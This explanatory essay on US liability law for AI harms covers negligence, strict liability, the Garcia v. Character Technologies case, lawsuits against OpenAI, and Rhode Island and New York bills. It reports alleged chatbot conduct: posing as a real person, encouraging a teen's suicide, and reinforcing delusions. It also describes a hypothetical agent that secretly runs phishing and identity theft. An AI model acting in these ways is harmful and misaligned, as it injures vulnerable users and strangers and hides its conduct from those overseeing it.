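# Kevin Frazier on liability for AI harms: tort law, products liability and safe harbors

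## Kevin Frazier and the basic law of liability for AI harms

Kevin Frazier is an American legal scholar at the University of Texas School of Law who writes about how the United States should govern artificial intelligence. Frazier argues that Congress should set uniform rules for managing AI risk, and that the country should not rely mainly on existing tort law (which lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them) or on differing state statutes. The main statement of this view is *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers.

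Frazier calls lawsuits like the one against the chatbot company Character.AI "unquestionably warranted", but objects to relying on tort law as the primary regulatory tool while judges lack technical expertise and social norms around AI are still forming. In November 2025 Frazier co-wrote a much harsher essay about the courts, *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Even that essay says some liability "will be necessary", for instance when a defective system causes a tangible injury.

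### Frazier's posts and outlook

Frazier came to Texas Law in Austin in the summer of 2025 as its first AI Innovation and Law Fellow and the first director of its AI Innovation and Law Program, according to the school's *Building the AI Future* (2025). Frazier is also a senior editor at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and co-hosts Scaling Laws, a podcast on AI policy. According to Texas Law's profile, Frazier's research focuses on designing "regulatory ecosystems that accelerate AI adoption and diffusion". So Frazier usually starts with how to get useful AI to more people, and treats liability as one of the things that can slow this down.

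Some of Frazier's other ties bear on the debate, since AI companies are the likely defendants in these lawsuits. In February 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), which promotes limited government and free markets, appointed Frazier an adjunct research fellow, and its announcement quotes Frazier warning against "reactionary, heavy-handed regulations". Frazier is also a senior fellow at two other policy organisations, the Abundance Institute and the Civitas Institute, and previously worked at Google, Verily and Cloudflare. Frazier founded a group of scholars that helps AI labs such as Anthropic fit their internal governance to their missions.

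Frazier does not argue for deregulation alone, though. *Clear Rules, Bold Innovation* opens by warning that a deregulatory agenda can itself stifle innovation, because hasty cuts may destroy the stable rules that help new firms and protect consumers. In an August 2026 article for the Cato Institute, Frazier called the cybersecurity, biological, surveillance and loss-of-control risks of the most advanced models "very much real". The article proposes that Congress charter specialised private bodies to test such models before and after release, each supervised by a federal agency that already knows the field. The proposal does not address the tort law question of who pays a person whom a model has already hurt.

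### Negligence and strict liability

Most tort law in the United States is state law, and many of its principles are common law, which judges developed case by case. Frazier gives tort law three purposes: to compensate people for harm, to deter excessively risky behaviour, and to do corrective justice by righting wrongs. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists the same first two but gives punishment as the third. A policy can serve one purpose without serving another. For example, a state fine on a careless company deters other companies but does not compensate the victim.

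Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff, the person who sues, must ordinarily prove four elements:

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care. A motorist owes reasonable care to pedestrians, while a doctor must meet the standards of the medical community.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of that duty, say by looking at a phone while driving.
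- Causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was direct enough. Defendants usually answer only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.
- Damages: the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises. Courts are more reluctant when the only loss is money, such as lost revenue.

Breach usually takes the most judgement to decide. Frazier says courts weigh how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the possible harm was, and how burdensome the safeguard would have been. Economists of law put the same idea in terms of cost, and the torts scholar Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the best precautions as those that are "cost justified in terms of damages averted". Suppose a $50,000 safeguard would remove a 1 percent chance of a $10 million injury. The expected harm averted is $100,000,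 twice the cost, so a company that skipped the safeguard looks careless. If the safeguard cost $200,000, skipping it would look much more reasonable. Juries seldom get numbers this clear, and for a new AI system there may be no good estimate of the probability.

Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. For example, someone who blasts with dynamite must pay for the damage it causes. The best-known modern branch is products liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products. The plaintiff must show that the defendant was a commercial seller of such products and sold this one, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. One reason for this rule is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can. Sharkey adds that the manufacturer is better placed to test the product, and that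 an injured customer would struggle to prove what went wrong in the factory.

### Three kinds of defect

That account depends heavily on the word "defective," which courts use in three senses. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, as when a soda bottle explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint itself, so every unit in the product line shares it. The third is a failure to warn customers about risks that are not obvious.

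Strict liability developed around manufacturing defects. In 1965 the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential but nonbinding summary of the law, endorsed a test based on whether ordinary consumers would consider the product unreasonably dangerous. According to Sharkey, plaintiffs then brought more and more claims about design and warnings, and the old reasoning fitted them poorly. A cracked bottle can be recognized as a mistake by comparing it with sound ones, but no such comparison is available for a product that came out exactly as its engineers intended. Every car could be safer if it were slower or heavier, so someone has to decide how much safety is enough.

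Courts therefore turned to a risk-utility test, under which they weigh a design's benefits against its dangers. The 1998 Restatement (Third) went further and required the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design that would reduce the risk while keeping the useful features. Sharkey notes that most courts have not adopted this requirement, but a majority now apply some form of risk-utility test to design and a reasonableness test to warnings. Both tests come close to negligence. This is easy to miss. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had to print a correction in the newsletter Hyperdimensional after writing that strict liability still covered design defects.

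The shift matters for Frazier's claim that applying strict liability to AI could spare plaintiffs from having to prove a lack of reasonable care. Frazier explains strict liability as responsibility "regardless of the care exercised" and gives the manufacture of consumer products as an example. That is right for manufacturing defects. But everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot uses much the same model, so a complaint about its behaviour will usually concern its design or warnings. In most courts, the plaintiff would still have to show something very like unreasonableness, though the jury would look more at the product and its alternatives than at the conduct of the people who built it. Sharkey counts this focus on the product as an advantage for AI cases, because a developer's internal practices are often hard to see.

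### Where AI strains these rules

A products liability claim requires a product, and courts have long been unsure whether software is one. They separated products from services, partly to keep doctors, accountants and architects out of strict liability, and they often asked whether the thing sold was tangible. Software fits neither test well. Ball describes an "implicit liability wall" around it: developers offer software as-is under licence terms that disclaim all liability, and lawyers have had trouble saying what standard of care a developer owes. Sharkey would have courts stop asking about tangibility and allow a claim when the technology exposes society to grave, widespread harm. That test would cover the big chatbots, but it is less clear what it would do for someone injured by an obscure program with a few hundred users. In its *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026), a proposal for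 state legislatures, the advocacy group Future of Life Institute cites the inconsistent results of existing law as one reason to write a statute.

An injured person must also work out whom to sue. A developer is the company that trains an AI model, and a deployer is a company or person that uses it in a product or service. In their R Street essay, Frazier and his co-author describe a longer chain, in which research labs build models, specialised firms adjust them with further training, platforms deploy them, and other businesses build them into applications. If a clinic's app recommends a dangerous dose, the clinic may blame the app maker, which blames the firm that trained the model on medical text, which blames the lab. The lab may reply that the patient ignored a warning on the screen. Frazier and his co-author think this uncertainty does damage even before anyone is hurt, because companies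 cannot price a risk that depends on how a future court will divide the blame.

Sharkey is more confident because courts have applied tort law to long supply chains before. They have held makers of component parts liable for defects, so a lab could be liable for a faulty model inside another company's product. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, the Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a bare-metal turbine could have a duty to warn even though others later added the parts containing asbestos. It was a maritime case, which limits how far it binds state courts, but by Sharkey's analogy, a company that learns that customers are retraining its image generator to produce abusive pictures may have a duty to warn or to build in safeguards.

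According to the Future of Life Institute's bill, leading developers routinely use contracts with business customers to shift liability downstream. These contracts can settle which of the signing companies pays, but they do little about harm to a bystander who isn't a party to them, as a reader of Ball's newsletter pointed out in reply to a proposal to rely more on contract.

Proof may be the hardest part for an injured person, because the developer holds the training data, the test results and the records of design choices. Even with that evidence, experts may disagree about why a model produced a particular answer, and a defendant can argue that models are so unpredictable that nobody could have foreseen the injury. Sharkey sees lawsuits as part of the remedy because the threat of liability pushes companies to keep testing after release, and litigation draws out facts that regulators can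 later use. Frazier and the co-author reply that litigation is slow and often buries useful information under confidentiality agreements. Most of the evidence that a public trial would put on the record may stay hidden if the case ends in a confidential settlement.

### The facts of Garcia v. Character Technologies

Frazier's 2025 essay opens with a case that raises nearly all of these problems. Character Technologies developed Character.AI, an app on which people exchanged messages with chatbots called characters. According to Jamie Milne's case brief, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, some were versions of celebrities or fictional people, and the company programmed them to mirror real conversation. Users could also create their own.

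Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using the app in April 2023, shortly after turning 14. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the lawsuit alleges that his mental health then declined severely, and that the app was designed to manipulate users through a program that "misrepresents itself as a real person" and even as a lover. He formed an intense emotional bond with a chatbot and died by suicide in February 2024. In his last conversation with the chatbot, he wrote of coming home to it, and it encouraged him to do so.

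His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Orlando. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet. Google is there because of its alleged role in helping to develop Character.AI. The case tracker of Tech Policy Press lists these claims:

- strict product liability
- negligence
- negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself establish the breach
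- wrongful death and survivorship, which cover the losses of the family and the claims the boy could have brought himself
- loss of filial consortium, meaning a parent's loss of a child's companionship
- unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants kept a benefit they should in fairness give up
- violations of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection statute
- intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct

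Privacy World's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Product Liability Tort Litigation* (2024) reports that Garcia pleaded defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Pleading both was sensible because, if a court decides that the app is not a product, the strict liability claims fall but the negligence claims may survive. The company did argue that its chatbot was not a product, on the grounds that it was software rather than a tangible good. Garcia would still have to prove causation, which is difficult in any suicide case because a defendant can point to other troubles in the person's life.

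### Who decides

These claims arise under state law, and courts, state legislatures and Congress can all affect their outcome. Courts have to decide whether the old legal categories fit, starting with whether a chatbot is a product. State legislatures can rewrite those categories, make it easier to sue, or enact a safe harbor (also called a liability shield), which protects a defendant from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Congress can also displace state law with federal law, which is called preemption, and would then have to choose which lawsuits survive.

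## Deciding a case in court under existing tort and products liability law

A judge must decide a case like Garcia's even if no legislature has written rules for AI. In the AI Frontiers essay, Frazier concedes that tort law has "remarkable adaptability" to new technology, because its core concepts extend readily to new products. Courts could hold careless drivers liable without a special law of cars.

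Frazier argues that courts would struggle to define reasonable care for AI. A jury judging a driver can draw on long-shared norms about speed, drinking and phone use, but AI developers have no such settled norms because their safety practices are still changing and their models still behave unpredictably. Judges without deep technical expertise would have to fill the gap, and Frazier fears that they could make "pivotal decisions that shape AI development in unintended ways". He therefore considers it premature to rely heavily on tort liability "as a primary regulatory tool".

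Frazier supports the Character.AI suit and isn't arguing that injured people should go uncompensated. The objection is to letting the outcomes of such suits become the country's primary rules for building AI. In practice, it is hard to compensate people through lawsuits without the outcomes also becoming rules to some extent. If a court makes one chatbot company pay because its app never checked users' ages, other chatbot companies will conclude that they must check ages too. And a judge can't dismiss a parent's claim on the ground that tort law is premature. Frazier's argument is addressed to Congress, and a judge deciding a case gets little from it beyond a reason for caution.

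Some scholars who want more liability agree with Frazier in ranking regulation above tort law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, wrote that they would probably choose administrative regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they wanted tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives. They also partly answered the worry that courts lack expertise, pointing out that regulators also know less than the companies, while a court at least examines a particular harm after it has happened. Industry norms are still unsettled, but courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so the legal standard can become clearer as industry practices settle.

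### The ruling in Garcia

On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the suit, a ruling that prompted Frazier's essay. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Garcia had not yet had to prove anything.

The judge first had to decide whether Character.AI was a product. Florida follows the 1965 Restatement, which lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the word. The judge therefore reviewed decisions from other courts. Most had refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, for instance when a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product after a driver, allegedly distracted by it, hit someone. That claim concerned how the app worked rather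 than any ideas it expressed.

The judge divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. Some concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent content, lacked reporting mechanisms, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The judge held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

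The line between design and expression is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft. A distracting alert can cause a crash regardless of its wording, but Sewell Setzer's alleged injury came through words. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That is persuasive for a missing age check, but less so for mannerisms such as a character typing "uhm" or insisting that it is a real person, because those design choices are also expression.

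The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. The judge let them rely on their users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the model's output is speech, which left their broadest argument open for later. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which courts protect, without explaining how it was similar. The judge also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered in a 2024 case whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, calls the judge's analysis "cursory".

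The judge had less difficulty with negligence. Garcia cited no authority for her theory that Character Technologies owed her son a duty because it controlled the app. But in a 1992 case involving a power company, Florida's Supreme Court had set out a general rule that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a foreseeable risk of harming others. The judge found that the defendants created such a risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. Applying the general rule to a chatbot showed the adaptability that Frazier concedes, and it took no technical expertise. That expertise would have been needed later, to decide what a reasonable chatbot company would have done.

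### The settlement and later lawsuits

No jury decided that question. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia and several other suits, and the law firm McGuireWoods notes that the broader questions of doctrine remain. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, who co-wrote the 2024 article, reports the settlement of Garcia and four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Defendants have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's opinion, which other courts are free to reject.

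Other plaintiffs continued to bring cases. The internet law scholar Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the decision would induce lawyers to file more of them. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Over two days in October 2026, OpenAI faced thirteen new complaints, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Eight came from state attorneys general, and Florida had already sued in June, bringing the number of states to nine.

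The private claims now go well beyond companion chatbots and suicide. In a case covered in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping their daughter alive. The state suits, by contrast, mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can win on these deception and privacy claims without any court deciding who should compensate an injured user.

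Frazier predicted that, without clear federal rules, rulings in suits like Garcia's would probably become the "default path" for handling AI harms. So far, the lawsuits have come much faster than the rulings. In July 2026, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements made by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A federal judge also let claims against OpenAI over a murder-suicide go ahead alongside a similar state case. That decision was about procedure, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, and neither it nor the Starbuck decision required anyone to pay.

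The first question in Garcia is still in dispute. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. These suits also raise a causation problem that Garcia did not, because another person chose to commit the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected courts to split on this problem, as they have over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

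Social media cases show that similar disputes can reach a jury verdict. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, won by a young woman who said a childhood addiction to their platforms had damaged her mental health, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. But most viable tort claims settle before a verdict, and those that don't can take years. Frazier was right that injured people would go to court, but judges have made few of the pivotal decisions he feared, and for now companies and victims have very little precedent to go on.

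### A worked comparison of negligence and strict liability

If courts started deciding many of these cases, the standard they chose would affect which AI systems companies release, as well as who pays for the harm afterwards. An invented example with simple numbers shows how.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm to strangers, an expected harm of $5 million. A $2 million safeguard would cut the chance to 4 percent and the expected harm to $2 million. Leaving it out is negligent because it would prevent $3 million of expected harm and cost only $2 million. Before any damages, the developer would earn $3 million from the release without the safeguard, or $1 million with it. Users would also gain $5 million of value that the developer cannot charge them for.

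| Expected result, in $ million | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings before damages | 3 | 1 |
| Harm to strangers | 5 | 2 |
| Developer's result under negligence alone | −2 | 1 |
| Developer's result under strict liability | −2 | −1 |
| Result for society, including users' gains | 3 | 4 |

Under negligence alone, the developer installs the safeguard and releases the agent. Because it has taken reasonable care, it owes nothing for the remaining $2 million of expected harm, and the strangers bear it. Under strict liability, the developer would owe that $2 million. It would lose $1 million by going ahead, so it cancels the release.

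Whether cancelling is a good outcome depends on how much users would gain. If they gained no more than they paid, the release would earn $1 million and do $2 million of harm, and strict liability would rightly stop it. With the users' $5 million gain included, cancelling costs society $4 million. Release is better for society whenever the benefit the company doesn't capture exceeds $1 million. The strongest form of the worry about innovation is that a company that pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the good it does will hold back some worthwhile products.

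The table also assumes that courts find every case of negligence and that every victim recovers in full. Suppose victims recover only half of what they are owed. Under negligence, the developer keeps half a million dollars if it skips the safeguard and $1 million if it installs it, so it still installs it. Under strict liability, it keeps half a million if it skips the safeguard and nothing if it installs it, so it skips the safeguard and releases the system anyway. Being careful can be worth more to a company under negligence because a careful company escapes liability altogether. In real cases, the share of harm recovered would probably differ between the two regimes, because victims don't have to prove carelessness under strict liability and more of them should succeed. Still, neither rule helps those victims who never learn that an AI system was involved.

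### Weil's case for liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helped design a Rhode Island liability bill, wrote *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) as a direct reply to Frazier's essay. He starts from the same uncertainty but reaches the opposite conclusion. Regulators who set rules in advance need some agreement about how dangerous AI is and how much safety is worth paying for, and experts disagree wildly about both. Weil argues that liability needs no such agreement because companies pay according to the injuries that actually occur. A developer who thinks the risk is tiny can release its model, and will pay for the injuries if that judgment is wrong.

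Weil's argument is a good answer to part of Frazier's. In the example, a court applying negligence has to know that the safeguard would have cut the risk from 10 percent to 4, which is the sort of technical finding Frazier doubts judges can make. A court applying true strict liability needs to know only what caused the harm and how large it was, though causation can be highly technical too. In products liability, most courts now decide design defect claims by weighing safeguards against their costs, so Weil's argument fits a new strict liability rule better than it fits the doctrine that Garcia invoked.

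Second, Weil argues that courts examine negligence narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they look at whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. In the example, they would examine only the $2 million safeguard, and no one would weigh the remaining $2 million of harm against the benefits of releasing the agent. Strict liability makes the developer weigh them.

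Weil's third argument concerns people who have no dealings with the company. Dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, which puts some pressure on a developer to be safe. A stranger whose savings an AI agent steals can't apply that pressure. The developer and its users enjoy the benefits while someone else bears the loss, much as a factory's neighbours bear its pollution. This argument is strongest for cyberattacks, fraud and shootings. It is weaker in Garcia's case because the injured person was a user, although a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot could hardly be expected to switch to a competitor.

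On innovation, Weil replies that if AI is as promising as both of them believe, developers will have strong incentives to invest even after paying for the harm they cause. That seems right for a very profitable product, but it doesn't address the agent in the example, which earns its developer little and its users a lot. The same may often be true of free tools and research models. A subsidy could make the agent worth offering, and so could charging its users another $1 million, but a court deciding an injury case can't order either.

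### Ramakrishnan and Geistfeld on improving the existing law

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, though many scholars would replace it. One reason is that courts applying negligence can weigh a model's benefits to people other than its developer, while strict liability may lead developers to withhold useful capabilities. Negligence also covers more cases than products liability, which generally requires a commercial sale or distribution. If a thief steals a company's poorly secured model, or a company causes harm with a model it uses only internally, a victim may have no products liability claim but can still argue that the company was careless.

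Negligence law rarely compensates purely financial or emotional losses. If a careless company's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations that cause severe distress, the victim may have no claim against anyone under existing doctrine. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them.

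The other problem is the cost of proving that the company was careless. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan thinks the family could probably find evidence of carelessness, but that having to find it would lower the value of a settlement and might deter them from suing. The proposed remedy would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour when the model has clearly malfunctioned. This would reduce the problem Frazier raises, since the jury would need less expert testimony about how the model works, but it would also bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability.

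Much would then depend on what counts as a malfunction. Mark Geistfeld, a torts scholar at New York University, argued in July 2026 that the 1998 Restatement's test, which treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended, gives the wrong answer for AI. The test is workable for an airbag, because the maker intends it to inflate under specific physical conditions, and an airbag that does so has worked even if the passenger still gets hurt. But developers write AI safety measures as goals, such as filtering out harmful content. Every harmful message that gets through is then a departure from the developer's intention and triggers strict liability, however good the filter was. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax. In the invented example, the developer would be strictly liable for the 4 percent of cases that the safeguard missed, because it intended to prevent them all.

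Geistfeld would return to the original meaning of the 1965 Restatement and have courts decide whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have had an adequate warning don't expect a filter to catch everything, so a single failure would not be enough for liability. The test suits ordinary users fairly well, but it is less clear what a child expects of a chatbot that insists it is human, and a bystander will not have read the warning. Companies might also avoid liability by warning everyone to expect very little.

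None of these changes would fix the problem that most troubles Ramakrishnan, which is that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems. Weil claims the opposite, that liable companies will look for dangers no regulator has thought of. Both effects are plausible, and Garcia illustrates the first. The complaint quoted concerns from Google employees that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. The judge found that the defendants owed a duty of care and cited those passages among the allegations that they knew of the risks. A company lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to put such concerns in writing.

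That matters more for AI than for most products, because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability alone inadequate and "in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to check that developers are looking for dangers and dealing with them.

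## Writing a liability law or a safe harbor

Unlike a court deciding one injury case, a legislature can make developers pay for harm without proof of carelessness, fine companies for skipping safety work even if no one has been hurt, or shield companies from lawsuits in return for doing that work. Frazier's essay for AI Frontiers describes a bill of each kind, from Rhode Island, New York and California.

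### Rhode Island's strict liability bill

Senator Victoria Gu sponsored S0358, the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design. Representative Lauren Carson introduced the House companion, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). Under the House text, a developer is strictly liable for an injury if all of these hold:

- The injured person was not a user of the model.
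- The model caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a mentally sound adult did it.
- The user neither intended that conduct nor could have reasonably anticipated it.
- The same goes for any intermediary that modified the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data).

The rule resembles the one that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit on the job, however carefully they supervised them. Frazier's essay correctly warns that the bill could make developers liable "even if they exercised considerable care", but it doesn't mention the bill's two defences. A developer avoids strict liability by proving that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The developer also avoids it if the model failed at its task in a way that would not be wrongful for a person. If an AI forecasting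 service misses a freak storm that any competent forecaster would have missed, the developer owes nothing under the bill.

This design partly addresses Frazier's worry that judges lack expertise. In a negligence case against a lab, the jury must work out what a careful lab would have done during training. Under the Rhode Island bill, the jury would decide whether the model's behaviour would have been wrongful in a person, which is a kind of judgement juries make all the time. The comparison is harder when no person does the job, as with a system that screens thousands of transactions a second.

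Many torts also depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and people disagree about whether an AI system can know or intend anything. The bill addresses this with a rebuttable presumption, an assumption that stands unless the other side disproves it. If the jury finds that a person who acted as the model did would have had the relevant state of mind, it presumes that the model had it too. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence, but cannot argue that AI systems have no mental states. Frazier says the presumption makes it much easier for plaintiffs to win, and it does, though they must first persuade the jury that a person would have had that state of mind.

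The bill applies only to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with copies and some modified versions. A copy that another company fine-tuned for $5 million seems to fall outside the bill, unless someone has also combined it with other software. The fine-tuning cost too much for the copy to count as a derivative and too little for it to count as a new covered model.

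### The phishing agent

Weil illustrates the gap in current law with an AI agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent concludes that phishing and identity theft are the easiest way to make money, and it hides what it is doing. A user who took reasonable care would neither prevent the scheme nor discover it.

Suppose one victim loses $20,000. The victim cannot sue the agent, which isn't a legal person and has no money. A negligence claim against the user fails because the user was not careless. The victim can still sue the developer, but Weil says that under current Rhode Island law the victim would have to prove that the developer failed to adopt a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. If nobody yet knows how to stop agents from doing this, there may be no such precaution, and the victim would bear the loss.

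Under the bill, the victim would first show that a person who sent those emails would have committed fraud. Fraud requires an intent to deceive. A person who wrote such emails and hid the evidence would plainly have had that intent, so the jury would presume that the agent had it too. The user did not intend the scheme and could not have anticipated it, and no intermediary had modified the model. Neither defence helps the developer, because a careful entrepreneur would not steal identities. The developer would therefore pay, since, as Weil puts it, if everyone else is innocent, "the buck should stop with the model developer".

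The wording of the House text could still prevent this result. It covers only injuries that would satisfy the "actual harm" element of an ordinary negligence claim. Since negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, a developer could argue that stolen money doesn't qualify. The condition about anticipation could also block recovery, because once the news had reported a few phishing agents, a developer could say that any user should have seen the risk. A user who saw the risk and took reasonable care would not be negligent, so the victim might again recover from no one.

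Carson's new version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), fixes the second problem by making the test whether the user was negligent, instead of whether the user could have anticipated the conduct. Its other changes are bigger. It lets users sue, not only strangers, so a family like Megan Garcia's could try to rely on it. It also drops the $100 million threshold and counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer.

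In return, developers get much stronger defences. Proof that the model met the human standard of care becomes an absolute defence, even against claims under the common law or existing statutes. A company that tested its model carelessly could therefore defeat an ordinary negligence suit if the model had behaved as a careful person would. The 2026 bill combines strict liability with a safe harbor, and some developers might prefer it to existing law. Its drafting is untidy, because the defences still refer to a "covered model", a term the new text no longer defines.

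A committee recommended S0358 for further study in March 2025, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead that June. The House committee also recommended the new version for further study in March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). In a letter opposing it, the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that a model's original developer has little visibility into or control over how others use it. That objection is fair for a model that many others use or modify. But the bill already excuses the developer when the negligence of a company that modified the model causes the harmful conduct, and in Weil's example nobody downstream had control either.

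### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act relies on the state, rather than victims, to take action against developers. As Frazier described it in June 2025, the bill would require developers of frontier models, which take the most computing power or money to build, to adopt written safety and security protocols before release to prevent critical harms such as mass casualties, a billion dollars of damage or autonomous criminal behaviour. The state attorney general would oversee developers, who could face penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025 that lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

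A law like this can work before anyone gets hurt, which is important for the largest harms. Under strict liability, a company that would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion has less reason to worry about a $50 billion disaster. An injured person would still need a tort claim, though a developer's failure to follow its own protocol might help prove carelessness.

### Frazier's objections to state statutes

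Frazier concludes in the essay that new state laws are as flawed as existing tort law "at this stage". One objection is that companies would not know what vague terms such as "reasonable protections" or "unreasonable risk" required, or which company in the chain had to meet the standard. Frazier overstates the point by writing that any one of the three bills would have this effect if it became law. The Rhode Island House text contains neither phrase and sets out in some detail who pays. Negligence law also relies on a standard of reasonableness, so companies would face much of the same uncertainty if legislatures did nothing.

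The other objections concern enforcement:

- State attorneys general, like judges, may lack technical expertise. Some bills would create specialist staff, but Frazier calls building enough capacity a substantial undertaking.
- There are too few qualified independent auditors to verify compliance.
- Weak enforcement may be inconsistent and fall hardest on smaller companies, which lack the big labs' compliance teams.
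- Companies may produce paperwork instead of real safety improvements, which Frazier calls "accountability theatre".

These are good objections to laws that require protocols and audits. A company could write a long safety protocol that changes nothing about its model, and an understaffed office might not notice. The objections are much weaker against S0358, which involves no filings or auditors and leaves enforcement to the people who were hurt. Weil answers the complaint about a patchwork of state laws in the same way, arguing that strict liability has "no compliance component that could vary across states". A lab would need to make its models safe enough that it could afford to pay for the harm they did, but it would not need separate safety procedures for Rhode Island.

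That reply is right about compliance, but strict liability rules can still differ in who must pay and for which injuries. Within about a year, Rhode Island's proposal changed its size threshold, who could sue and which defences were available. If ten states passed ten versions, labs and their insurers would have to estimate their exposure under each one, even though labs would not have ten sets of procedures to follow.

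Weil also argues that tort law tends to converge on its own, since the basic elements of negligence are very similar across the states even though no federal law requires it. States agree less on some questions that matter a lot for AI, such as whether software is a product and whether a plaintiff must offer a reasonable alternative design, and convergence on those could take many years.

### The $6,000 privacy policy

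At a House hearing in September 2025, Frazier gave an example of what differing state laws can cost a small company. Frazier told Representative Lance Gooden that changing a privacy policy may cost $6,000 in outside lawyers' fees, about 11 percent of the company's $55,000 in monthly revenue and operating expenses. Frazier cited research by Engine, which advocates for startups, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025).

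Engine's *The newest attempt at a federal privacy framework* also gives $55,000 as the amount an average seed-stage startup with venture funding operates on each month. Engine's cost figures are larger than Frazier's. Its 2023 report found that startups spend $100,000 to $300,000 or more on privacy compliance under current state laws, and that each additional state adds $15,000 to $60,000 or more. Frazier's figure covers a single task, so it may be a small part of those totals.

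The evidence is limited even as a measure of privacy costs. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *State Data Privacy Laws*, a student interviewed people at startups, who have an interest in lighter rules. Engine presented the results as a case for a uniform federal privacy law.

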